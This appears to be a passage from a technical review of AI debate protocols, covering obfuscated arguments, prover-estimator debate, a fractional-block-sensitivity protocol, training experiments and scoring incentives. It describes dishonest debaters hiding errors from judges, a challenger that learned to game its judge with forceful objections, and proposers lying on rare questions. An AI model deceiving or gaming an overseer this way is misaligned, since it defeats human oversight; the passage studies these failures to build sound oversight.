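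If a judge rejected any argument in which the challenger claimed there was a hidden error, a dishonest challenger could defeat a long, correct argument by making that claim.

In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument. The proposer says that an error is unlikely enough for the judge to trust the conclusion, and the challenger says that it isn't. Every step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost every step will be correct if it is obfuscated. In the example with 1,024 leaf claims, a judge who checks one at random will find it correct 99.9% of the time even though the conclusion is false.

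The team's 2019 rules treated an argument as correct if the challenger couldn't show a flaw, which lets obfuscated arguments win. The opposite rule would reject honest arguments whenever they were too long to check in full. If a judge believes each of 1,000 steps has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all the steps are correct is only 37%.

Barnes and Christiano looked for features that might identify obfuscated arguments. One is that the argument isn't the debater's real reason for its belief. But honest experts may also have to give an argument other than their real reason, because a layperson has no reason to trust an expert's intuitions.

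Another possible sign, that the argument is long and fails if any one of many statements is wrong, also appeared in the team's honest arguments. They wrote out parts of two, and each had around 30 statements with less than half of the argument expanded. The two sides' probabilities for a leaf claim differed by at most about four percentage points, roughly 100% against 96%. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable.

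An honest argument can also fail at a step because the debater is unprepared. In one debate about icebergs, the honest side would probably have lost if the judge had checked a particular statement, because the debater hadn't thought enough about which Wikipedia passages could support it. The debater would have needed to rebuild that part of the argument to cover gravity and the buoyancy from both water and air. A judge who found this weak step might mistake it for the hidden error.

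### How large an argument can be

If the challenger has no idea where an error is, it can do no better than choose subclaims at random. Barnes and Christiano conclude that one can trust an argument only if random choices would find its flaws. This is possible only if the argument is small enough that a random search would find even a single error, or robust enough that its conclusion is right unless it contains many errors.

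During training, the search for a flaw can extend over many debates. If a model learns to use obfuscated arguments with 1,024 leaf claims and plays 100,000 training debates, choosing a leaf claim at random in each debate will expose it about 98 times. If the arguments have a million leaf claims, the chance of catching it even once is only about 9%. Debate can therefore still help with arguments too large for an unaided person, but Barnes and Christiano suspect that those arguments must be small compared with the computation used in training.

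Size matters much less for a robust argument, for the same reason that a few random checks are enough for the robust circuits described earlier.

Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is either small enough or robust enough.

The same difficulty affects iterated amplification, a related proposal in which a model answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones. If the model can't answer some of those, it may reach a wrong conclusion. An observer can't always tell a bad split from a good one without going through the whole tree of questions.

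### Proposed ways out

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step. To win that debate, the challenger must convince the judge that the proposer could not find a flaw even if there were one. This might work for RSA-2048, where the difficulty of factoring is well known. In physics, though, the only reason to believe this may be that someone who has solved many problems feels that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean. The judge doesn't share that experience, and debate is poorly suited to conveying it.

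The rules could also ban certain kinds of argument. It would be easy to write a rule against proving that a number is prime by splitting up its possible factors. But the physics arguments had no such obvious form, and banning long arguments that depend on every step would exclude many honest ones. Even experts can't always recognise a bad argument, since mathematicians have accepted some incorrect proofs for years.

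Debaters could also state probabilities, so that the challenger can say how likely each subclaim is to be wrong. But if the judge rewards whichever debater comes closer to the outcome, the scoring can favour overconfidence. If the true probability of a statement is 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%, that debater will beat an honest one 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead use a proper scoring rule, which gives debaters their best average score when they state the probabilities they actually believe.

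This gives honesty an advantage on average, but the advantage can be extremely small. In the argument with 1,024 leaf claims, the honest challenger says that each has a 99.9% chance of being true, and the proposer says 99.99%. The proposer scores slightly better in 1,023 cases out of 1,024 and much worse in the other one. A judge who mistakenly rejects 1% of true leaf claims would reject about ten of them for every false one the debate reaches. These mistakes would affect the scores far more than the hidden error would.

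Separate probabilities also don't show when subclaims conflict. A challenger who knows that exactly one of two subclaims is true, but not which, might rate each at 50%. Barnes and Christiano therefore have debaters answer each question on the assumption that the proposer's earlier answers are correct. The challenger can then rate the first subclaim at 50% and the second, assuming the first is true, at 0%. But if the next round is about the second subclaim, the proposer can assume the first. Over many rounds, the proposer could accumulate the false assumptions needed to build an obfuscated argument.

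Barnes and Christiano saw two remaining options. Researchers could look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws. Later protocols do this by requiring arguments whose conclusions hold even if a few steps are wrong. Researchers could also find ways to trust what a model has learned from data without making it argue for each conclusion.

### Do trained models argue like this?

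Three training experiments from 2026 give some indirect evidence. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models with one to eight billion parameters on questions about long passages. One model split a claim into subclaims, and the other estimated the probability that each subclaim was true. This protocol is meant to prevent obfuscation, but neither model learned to do its part well. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the probabilities stayed close to 50%.

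An irrelevant subclaim is a much cruder fault than a plausible subclaim that hides an error. Guan and Hou also didn't measure obfuscation, and they kept the debates shallow to save computation, which ruled out the long chains of subclaims where obfuscation should be most effective. Their experiment shows that this kind of training can fail before the debaters are skilled enough for obfuscation to arise.

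When Kenton and colleagues trained stronger debaters on competition mathematics, they had to limit the length of critiques to stop the challenger from winning by surface-level persuasion. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that the same limit could also keep out substantive criticism and cause the judge to miss subtle flaws. The experiment didn't test whether the proposer could hide an error in a long chain of subclaims.

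*Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, a forum post from July 2026, describes challengers that learned to condemn solutions whether or not they were correct, for example by calling correct ones incomplete or saying they fell short of a proof. This is a little like a dishonest challenger insisting that a long, sound argument must have a mistake somewhere. But these were short solutions to competition problems, capped at 768 tokens, and forceful language appears to have swayed the judge.

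## Can a protocol demand arguments that survive a few wrong steps?

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if many of its steps would have to be wrong for its conclusion to be wrong. Two later protocols require this, so a proposer loses if a few small errors could overturn its argument, even when the argument is correct. In return, the challenger no longer has to know where a flaw is.

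Brown-Cohen and colleagues published prover-estimator debate in 2025 and corrected it in July 2026. Li and colleagues built on this work with a simpler protocol for the same class of problems.

### Estimating instead of choosing

In ordinary recursive debate, the challenger picks the subclaim for the next round, whereas in prover-estimator debate the proposer picks it and the challenger only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs. A reviewer can't say exactly where they are, and whoever wrote it may not know either, but the reviewer can still give sensible odds that the code has bugs.

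A debate goes as follows:

1. The proposer says whether the claim is true, and the challenger gives a probability that it is.
2. The proposer says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The challenger gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The protocol draws random answers to the subclaims from these probabilities and combines them by the agreed rule. The proposer gains if the result differs from the challenger's earlier probability in the direction the proposer named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
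5. The proposer picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and the next round is about that subclaim.
6. At a leaf claim, the judge gives the true answer, and the proposer gains or loses the difference between that answer and the challenger's probability.

The proposer also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from the challenger's first probability matches the proposer's answer. The challenger loses whatever the proposer gains.

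In the obfuscated argument described earlier, the proposer supports a false claim *F* with *A* and "if *A*, then *F*", where neither debater knows whether *A* is true. The challenger can now say that exactly one of the two subclaims is true, and that each has a 50% chance of being the true one. These estimates imply that *F* is false, which matches what the challenger said at the start, so the proposer gains nothing from comparing them with that earlier answer. To gain anything later, the proposer has to pick a subclaim and say whether 50% is too high or too low, but it can only guess, so on average it wins nothing.

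An honest proposer wins because the stakes rise each round. Suppose a claim is true, the debate has three rounds, and the stakes are 1/256 at the start, then 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4 in the three rounds, and 1 at the leaf. The challenger insists that the claim is certainly false, which gains it 1/256. Its estimates for the subclaims must now support this, so if doubts about subclaims can grow at most fourfold when combined, it has to give some subclaim at least a 25% chance of being false. The proposer picks that subclaim. In the next round, the challenger must give some subclaim at least a 1/16 chance of being false, and in the round after that, at least 1/64. The judge finds the leaf claim true, so the challenger loses 1/64, four times what it gained.

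If the argument is a chain in which all 99 subclaims must hold, the challenger can do much better. It says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This implies that the claim is certainly false, although the challenger gives each subclaim only a 1/99 chance of being false. After three rounds of this, it gives the leaf about a one-in-a-million chance of being false. It loses far less there than it gained at the start, so it gains overall by denying a true claim.

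### The error in the first definition

Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such chains with a stability condition. In the corrected version, a decomposition is *ρ*-stable if a challenger that misstates each subclaim's probability by at most *ε* can shift the conclusion's probability by at most *ρε*. In the example with fourfold growth, *ρ* is 4.

The first version measured these misstatements by the conditional probability of each subclaim, given the answers to the ones before it. The corrected version uses each subclaim's overall, or marginal, probability. Chen, Li and Xun, who joined the paper for the revision, found and fixed the mistake.

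The difference matters when doubts are shared. Suppose a claim holds if at least 50 of 99 papers support it, and all 99 do. A challenger could say there is a 1% chance that all 99 are worthless, perhaps because they used the same faulty dataset, and that otherwise they are all fine. The challenger has misstated each paper's marginal probability by only one percentage point. But it has also implied that if the first paper is worthless, the second is certain to be worthless too, and that conditional probability is off by 100 points.

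The first definition covered only challengers whose conditional probabilities were all nearly right. If every conditional doubt is at most 1%, the chance that 50 of the 99 papers fail is practically zero, so a majority vote seems to remove small errors. When doubts are shared, the errors remain, and the challenger can even increase them by claiming a 1.98% chance that 50 papers chosen at random all fail. The probability for each paper is then still off by one percentage point, but the probability for the conclusion is off by almost two.

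The first version of the definition required the error in a claim to be smaller than the errors in its subclaims. Under the corrected version, errors can grow by a factor of *ρ* at each level, and the stakes grow by the same factor to compensate.

### Completeness and soundness after the correction

Both guarantees concern the proposer's average payoff. The completeness guarantee requires that the proposer can answer every subclaim correctly and has a *ρ*-stable decomposition. The proposer's expected reward over *d* rounds is then at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup>, whatever the challenger does. If each condition can fail on up to a fraction *γ* of questions, the guarantee still holds for at least a fraction 1 − 2*γ* of questions.

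For soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that every proposer strategy has a counter-strategy that keeps the proposer's average reward below

(share of questions answered correctly)/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> + *η*,

where *η* can be as small as one likes if the challenger gets more computation. This holds even if the proposer's arguments are unstable and nobody can answer the subclaims. With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds, a proposer that is always right earns at least 1/256, and one that is right half the time earns at most 1/512 plus *η*.

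Together, these results imply that if each of the two conditions for completeness holds on all but a fraction *ε* of questions, the proposer answers less than a fraction 5*ε* of the questions wrongly at equilibrium, which is where training should end up.

The proof of soundness starts with a challenger that assigns every combination of answers the same probability. If some test based on the proposer's own behaviour can distinguish the challenger's estimates from the true answers, the challenger adjusts its estimates. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test works, and the proposer can no longer benefit from the remaining errors. Nobody can run this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good challenger of limited size exists, but training would have to find it some other way.

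In the corrected proof, the size limit grows as 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims per split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims, about a billion for ten, and a 90-digit number for 99 papers, so the theory applies only to splits into a few subclaims.

The challenger must also know roughly what the proposer knows. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving says that a much stronger proposer could make arguments that it can navigate but the challenger can't defend against. He expects this won't happen if the two are similar models and the challenger can see the proposer's thoughts or context.

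Another reader asked what happens if the judge is biased, for example toward believing claims that sound positive. The proposer writes the subclaims, so it could word them to make the judge's answers inconsistent. The challenger would then lose either by disagreeing with the judge or by contradicting itself. Irving agreed that systematic bias was a big issue and hoped for protocols that can withstand some forms of it.

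### How easily a few errors overturn a conclusion

The corrected stability condition matches fractional block sensitivity, a number that complexity theorists already used. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) traces this number to papers from 2013 and 2016, and a closely related measure to work by Scott Aaronson in 2008. These theorists wanted to know how many bits of an input a verifier must look at to confirm the value of a function.

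In a debate, the function is the rule for combining subclaims, and the input is the proposer's list of answers. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing all the answers in it would change the conclusion. To find the fractional block sensitivity, one gives each sensitive block *B* a weight *w*<sub>*B*</sub> of zero or more and makes the total as large as possible:

maximise Σ<sub>*B*</sub> *w*<sub>*B*</sub>, such that Σ<sub>*B* containing *i*</sub> *w*<sub>*B*</sub> ≤ 1 for every subclaim *i*.

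The limit caps each subclaim's total weight at 1. If a block's weight is multiplied by 1%, it can be read as the chance a challenger gives that the block is the set of wrong answers. The challenger then doubts no subclaim by more than 1% in total. If the fractional block sensitivity is 4, the challenger can make the conclusion at most 4% doubtful.

This is a linear program, and every linear program has a dual, a matching problem with the same optimal value. In this case, the dual gives a weight *t*<sub>*i*</sub> of zero or more to each subclaim instead of each block:

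minimise Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *t*<sub>*i*</sub>, such that Σ<sub>*i* in *B*</sub> *t*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ 1 for every sensitive block *B*.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the two problems as packing and hitting. The packing problem is to pack blocks as tightly as the subclaims allow, and the hitting problem is to put weights on subclaims so that they hit every block.

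Li and colleagues use the dual to tell the challenger where to look. In their example, an AI agent doing social science research claims that a statistical assumption is justified. The claim counts as true if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the proposer says that 66 support the assumption. A majority is 50, so the claim is false only if at least 17 of those 66 answers are wrong. The smallest sensitive blocks are therefore the sets of 17 papers among the 66.

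The dual gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 a weight of zero. Any 17 of the 66 then have a total weight of 1, and all the papers together have a weight of 66/17, or about 3.9. The other linear program reaches the same value by spreading weight evenly over the blocks of 17. The challenger should therefore pick one of the 66 papers at random. If the claim is false, the challenger has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of picking a wrong answer.

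| Papers claimed in support, out of 99 | Wrong answers needed to overturn the claim | Fractional block sensitivity | Chance of picking a wrong answer if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | At least 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | At least 11% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | At least 18% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | At least 26% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | At least 51% |

With 50 papers, one wrong answer reverses the majority, so the challenger has to check all 50 to be sure. A chain in which all 99 subclaims must hold is worse. Each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the fractional block sensitivity is 99.

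### Objecting to the argument's shape

At the start of Li and colleagues' protocol, everyone agrees on a limit *ρ* for fractional block sensitivity. In each round, the proposer splits its claim into subclaims and answers them. The challenger then solves the dual, which gives each subclaim a weight. If the fractional block sensitivity is above *ρ*, the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the next round is about that subclaim.

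With a limit of 4, a proposer needs at least 66 supporting papers, since 65 would give 65/16, or slightly more than 4.

Suppose the proposer's answer to the current claim is wrong and it passes the checks. As in any recursive debate, at least one of its answers to the subclaims must also be wrong. Reversing all the wrong ones would give the true answers, and with them the right conclusion. The wrong answers therefore form a sensitive block. Call it *B*. The dual weights on *B* add up to at least 1, and the weights on all the subclaims add up to at most *ρ*. The challenger's chance of picking a wrong answer is

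Σ<sub>*i* in *B*</sub> *t*<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *t*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ 1/*ρ*.

If it does, the proposer starts the next round defending another wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies. This continues for all *d* rounds with probability at least *ρ*<sup>−*d*</sup>, in which case the judge sees an error at the leaf. A proposer that fails an earlier check loses sooner.

With a limit of 4 and three rounds, a false claim loses each debate with probability at least 1/4<sup>3</sup> = 1/64. The full tree has 99<sup>3</sup> = 970,299 leaf claims. Repeating the debate a multiple of *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> log *n* times makes the chance of missing the error negligible for a question of length *n*. Here, 293 debates are enough to catch a false claim with 99% probability. The proposer writes 297 subclaims in each debate, so it writes at most 87,021 in total, and the judge checks at most 293 leaves.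 In doubly-efficient debate, the judge would need to check only once, but the debaters would have to work through the whole tree.

If every split were a chain of 99 steps, the guarantee would fall to one debate in 970,299, and checking every leaf would take less work. Smaller splits don't help. A chain split in half at each round has a fractional block sensitivity of only 2, which would pass a limit of 4, but a chain of about a million steps takes 20 rounds, so the guarantee is again about one debate in 2<sup>20</sup>, or roughly a million. The guarantee therefore depends on the number of rounds as much as on the limit.

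The numbers above assume that the judge never makes a mistake. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true leaf claims, an honest proposer will lose at least one of 293 debates about 95% of the time. One would then have to compare loss rates per debate, which would be 1% for the honest proposer and about 2.5% for the dishonest one, a small difference to train on.

Li and colleagues point out that the challenger needs to understand only the structure of the argument, not which answers are right. A simple program could be the challenger if it can solve the dual. The dual is easy to solve for a majority vote, where all the supporting papers are alike, but an irregular rule for combining *q* subclaims can have almost 2<sup>*q*</sup> sensitive blocks. A capable challenger is still useful because, if it knows where an error is, it can go straight to it and win the first debate.

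### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that their protocol is close to the best possible. Suppose every split in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least *ρ*. A checker that gives the right verdict with probability at least 1 − *ε*, whether the claim is true or false, must ask at least (1 − 2*ε*)*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> questions about leaf claims. For *ρ* = 4, three rounds and 99% reliability, the minimum is 63 questions. The protocol uses 293 debates, which is less than five times that minimum.

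However the checker spreads its questions, there is a set of leaf claims that it is unlikely to ask about and that would reverse the conclusion if they were all wrong. If it asks *m* questions, the chance that it asks about any of these claims is at most *m*/*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup>. If it asks about none of them, it gets the same answers whether the conclusion is true or false. In the chain of 99 steps, the set contains only the step the checker is least likely to examine.

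The bound holds even for a checker that sees the whole tree in advance and has an honest challenger to help it. But it applies to the total number of questions asked by the challenger and the judge, including any the challenger asks to predict what the judge would say, so the single human check in doubly-efficient debate doesn't contradict it.

The proof assumes that every leaf claim is about a different question. If all the steps in a chain were about the same question, one check would settle them all. The proof also treats human judgment as a black box, so the only way to learn the answer to a question is to ask a human. But real questions are often related. If 50 papers rely on the same dataset, a challenger that finds a fault in the dataset has learned something about all of them. Li and colleagues conclude that a better protocol would have to relax the black-box assumption in some way,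 and wonder whether it could exploit the limits on the proposer's computation.

A similar limit applies without a challenger. *How to Avoid Debate* cites a result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover protocol can efficiently check every computation that consults a black box. If the output depends on every one of the black box's answers being right, the verifier has to check them all. The robustness condition that Chen, Kalai and Xi use instead is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity. A computation that tolerates a fraction *ε* of wrong answers has a fractional block sensitivity of at most 1/*ε*, which is 100 if it tolerates 1%. The dual can do better because its weights need not be equal. In the example with 66 papers, the challenger ignores the 33 that the proposer says don't support the claim.

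### Every question, or questions on average

The two protocols give different guarantees but cover the same problems, since a decomposition is *ρ*-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the true answers is at most *ρ*.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues' protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the next subclaim | The proposer | The challenger |
| What the challenger provides | Probabilities for all the subclaims | An objection to the argument's sensitivity, or a choice of subclaim |
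| What the guarantee covers | The average over many questions | Each question |
| The honest challenger's strategy | Depends on the proposer's strategy | The same against every proposer |
| Type of equilibrium | Stackelberg | Dominant strategy |

An average-case guarantee can miss failures on rare questions. If a proposer lies about only one kind of question, which makes up 0.1% of the training set, its average reward will barely fall. With a worst-case guarantee, repeated debates will expose a lie about any particular question.

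In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses the best response to it. In prover-estimator debate, the proposer must commit first because the proof constructs the challenger's estimates for a particular proposer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the challenger several times for each update to the proposer, so that the proposer always trains against an opponent that has adapted to it.

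A dominant strategy works whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues describe honesty as dominant for both sides, and expect equilibria in dominant strategies to be much easier to reach in training. For the challenger, the claim applies to repeated debates. In any one debate, following the weights may give it only a 1 in 64 chance of winning, and a challenger that knows where the error is would do better to ignore them.

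### Correct arguments that lose

Both protocols reject some correct arguments. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, the claim is true, but an honest proposer that reports 50 loses. It can't safely report 66 instead, because 16 of those 66 answers would be false and the challenger would pick one of the false ones about 24% of the time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the judge can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable. The proposer needs to find only one stable decomposition, and training should teach it to use that one. They also argue that people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgments all being right. Scientists who combine many studies run a similar check by leaving out one study at a time to see whether the result changes.

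Distrusting an argument because one wrong step would break it seems less fair when the claim really does depend on every part. If a code change touches 300 functions and works only if they all do, the argument that it works has a fractional block sensitivity of 300. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the proposer supply enough tests to make it likely that the code works, even if no single test is convincing. But the rule for combining subclaims has to give the right answer, and a program can pass most of its tests and still fail in production because of a library version. A proposer could honestly defend a weaker claim, such as that most of the functions work, but this may not be what the developer needs to know.

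Backing up each step with more evidence helps less than one might hope. In 2025, using the first definition, Brown-Cohen and Irving said that an argument can be made stable by giving each basic claim enough independent evidence and taking a majority vote over it. Now suppose, under the corrected definition, that each of 99 necessary steps has three pieces of evidence and needs two of them to hold. The challenger can doubt two pieces for the same step together, so the argument's fractional block sensitivity is 148.5. That is half of what it would be if all 297 pieces had to hold, but more than for the 99 steps alone. The judge would also need some way to tell whether the evidence is independent, and asking about each piece separately doesn't reveal this.

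Barnes, who described the obfuscation problem in 2020, praised the technical work in her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post but thought it shouldn't change anyone's view of the problem very much. Her original examples remain unsolved. She thought the hard part had always been telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol can guard against deception simply by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She called the paper's title "a bit misleading". She also noted that the definition excluded any argument in which all the steps must be correct, such as a proof. The corrected definition allows errors to grow somewhat but still excludes long chains.

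She saw some reasons for hope. Obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct for most claims. The honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. A better protocol might make it possible to tell when debaters understand a subject well enough to locate any flaw in an argument. For instance, mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma in a proof about primes is right, though they couldn't say which range of numbers contains a factor.

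Nobody knows how often a true claim has a stable argument. Jacob Pfau, another commenter, suggested a test in which debaters argue about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

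### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou trained small models to play prover-estimator debate in its 2025 form. Each debate was about whether a given answer to a multiple-choice reading question was correct. In the main experiments, one copy of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 was the proposer and another was the challenger. Larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge. Each leaf claim was checked several times and decided by majority vote.

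Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per claim. After every iteration, the challenger learned to reduce the squared difference between its probabilities and the judge model's answers. The proposer trained by reinforcement learning every five iterations, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model.

Neither the proposer nor the challenger improved much. The challenger's accuracy stayed around 60%. The proposer's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the untrained model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters showed the same pattern. The largest took four days to complete 120 iterations. Some of the scores are also unreliable because the software recorded an error of zero, the score for a perfect estimate, when the untrained challenger failed to give a valid probability.

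The game differed from the theoretical one in several ways. In the theory, the proposer must say whether an estimate is too high or too low, the stakes rise each round, and one side's gain is the other's loss. In Guan and Hou's version, as they describe it, the proposer only chose a subclaim. It was rewarded for exposing bad estimates and reaching correct answers, while the challenger trained separately for accuracy. The challenger also received the judge model's answers to intermediate subclaims, which nobody could check directly in real use.

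Guan and Hou's evidence doesn't establish their claim that the failures come from a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn by gradient descent, rather than from scale. They list small models, limited computation and noisy rewards among the likely causes, and the proposer changed too little to test the incentives. They name direct answering and ordinary debate as baselines but report mainly training measurements, so the trial also can't show whether prover-estimator debate does worse than these alternatives.

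It does show that a working version needs two skills the theory assumes: splitting a claim into relevant subclaims and giving meaningful probabilities for them. Guan and Hou propose teaching these skills separately before the models compete, starting with leaf claims that a program can check. Li and colleagues' protocol would not need probabilities, but the proposer would still have to produce sensible subclaims. They report no training experiments.

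## What gives a challenger reason to probe a claim?

In Li and colleagues' protocol, a simple program can choose which subclaim to dispute, but in most other versions of debate, the challenger is a trained model whose reward depends on winning. If the proposer opens with "this code works" and the challenger asks nothing, the judge sees an unsupported claim and nothing to indicate that it might be wrong. Letting the proposer leave out detail until challenged is therefore safe only if the challenger gains by questioning wrong claims, and it helps if questioning correct ones earns less.

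### Objections that cost nothing

Irving and colleagues designed debate as a zero-sum game, so the challenger has reason to raise any objection that improves its chance of winning. Whether the objection is true matters to the challenger only if it affects the judge's decision.

Suppose a judge model votes eight times on a correct solution, and the challenger's reward is its share of the votes. If the challenger admits the solution is correct, the proposer gets all eight votes and the challenger gets 0. If the challenger invents a flaw and sways one vote, it gets 0.125. If it sways no votes, it gets 0, the same as for conceding, so training should teach the challenger to object every time.

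Under the OpenAI team's 2019 rules, a contested objection could decide the whole debate. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning has reason to raise any objection with a better than 10% chance of success. The honest debater should contest the objection only if contesting gives a better chance of winning than conceding.

Suppose an objection has a 15% chance of success. If the honest debater contests it, they win 85% of the time. If conceding it would give them an 88% chance of winning, they should concede, even though the judge would probably have rejected the objection.

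A debater who is ahead also has a reason not to point out a flaw. Suppose the honest debater has a 90% chance of winning and notices a real flaw that the judge would agree is a flaw 80% of the time. Raising it lets the opponent make the whole debate depend on that point, which would cut the honest debater's chance of winning to 80%.

### What silence tells the judge

When a debate ended with every objection conceded, Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that they would probably have accepted each of those objections, and that no other claim was open to an obvious objection they would have accepted. The two examples above break both assumptions. The team was "pretty sure" the instruction was wrong but had no replacement. What the judge should infer depends on when debaters object and concede, and debaters decide that by predicting what the judge will infer. If both debaters stop objecting,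 it may be only because neither expects to gain much by continuing.

The value of silence also depends on how the challenger treats correct claims. Suppose 10% of a proposer's claims are wrong, and compare three imaginary challengers:

| Challenger | Objects to wrong claims | Objects to correct claims | Chance the claim is wrong after silence | Chance the claim is wrong after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
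| Idle | 0% | 0% | 10% | No objections |
| Selective | 80% | 5% | 2.3% | 64% |
| Objects to nearly everything | 99% | 95% | 2.2% | 10.4% |

The judge learns nothing from an idle challenger's silence. An objection from a challenger that objects to nearly everything is almost as uninformative, unless the judge can assess its content.

In recursive debate, the judge relies heavily on which claims the challenger leaves unchallenged. Suppose a judge who can add only two numbers at a time has to settle the sum of a list of 1,024. The proposer splits the list in half nine times, and the judge checks one pair. The judge can trust the sums of the other 511 pairs only by assuming that the challenger would have challenged a wrong one. If the judge instead believed whichever debater had the better record, a proposer with a good record would have no reason to split the list, because each partial sum would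 give the challenger something more to attack.

### Charging for the next round

The OpenAI team's 2020 rules tried to address a related abuse. If the rules pick a debater at random to choose the next subclaim, a dishonest debater can return to the same question whenever its turn comes, and the debate may go on without reaching anything the judge can check.

To fix this, the team made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next subclaim. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do this. If neither is, the debate ends. If only one is, that debater chooses. If both are, one of them is picked at random to choose.

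With a penalty of 0.01 points each time, a debater who repeats a question 20 times loses 0.2 points. The penalty also makes silence easier to interpret, because if neither debater accepts it, neither expects continuing to be worth the lost points.

But a per-round penalty can also deter honest checking. In the obfuscated argument with 1,024 leaf claims described earlier, a challenger that chooses at random for ten rounds has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the error. If catching it earns one point, the search gains about 0.001 points on average and loses 0.1 in penalties. The penalty would have to fall below about 0.0001 points per round to make the search worthwhile, and a penalty that low would do little to discourage looping.

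### Scoring probabilities

The 2020 rules also replaced winning and losing with the proper scoring rule mentioned earlier. One debater's score is the logarithm of a ratio:

score = ln(*p*<sub>1</sub>/*p*<sub>2</sub>),

where *p*<sub>1</sub> is the probability that this debater gave to the outcome and *p*<sub>2</sub> is the probability that the opponent gave to it. The opponent's score is the negative of this, so the game is still zero-sum.

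In the earlier example, a statement is 98% likely to be true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. The honest debater loses ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02, if the statement is true, and gains ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3, if it is false. On average, the honest debater gains about 0.09.

This rule penalizes exaggerated doubt. A challenger that believes a subclaim is 98% likely to be true but reports 60% loses about 0.42 on average to an opponent that reports 98%, whereas it would lose nothing if it also reported 98%.

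The rule rewards debaters for predicting the judge's verdict, though, so a challenger who can talk the judge out of a correct belief still gains by raising the objection and assigning the subclaim a low probability.

### Making it worthwhile to concede

The forum essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes giving up zero-sum scoring. The judge assesses each statement as the debaters make it. A debater earns 1 point for what looks like a decisive refutation of the previous statement, and the other debater loses 2. Conceding, or saying something unconvincing, earns 0. Points accumulate, so a debater caught in a lie early still has as much reason to be honest afterwards as before.

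In the essay's example, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill. One system recommends buying a kitten. A second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing donuts to work instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts. The second has no good answer, so it concedes and avoids losing another 2 points.

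The penalty has to be larger than the prize because the debate might end before anyone exposes a lie. Suppose a debater makes a false refutation that convinces the judge, and the opponent will expose it if the debate continues. If the debate ends after each turn with probability *p*, the false refutation earns

1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

on average, which is negative if *p* is below one half. With a penalty of only 1, it would earn *p*, so a lie would always pay a little.

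The same penalty can discourage a truthful challenger from objecting. An objection is worth making only if it is more than twice as likely to convince the judge as to draw a convincing reply, true or false. If the judge is easy to fool, the best strategy may be to give up immediately. Honest debaters would also concede as soon as they could, leaving few long debates from which to learn how to answer a dishonest objection.

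Vojtech Kovarik, whose argument the essay discusses, wants to keep zero-sum scoring for this reason. He imagines a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but have a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will point it out if confusion leads to a draw, but may not if confusion means that both sides lose. In a later edit, the essay's author conceded that the essay offers little argument for preferring non-zero-sum scores.

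### When checking does not pay

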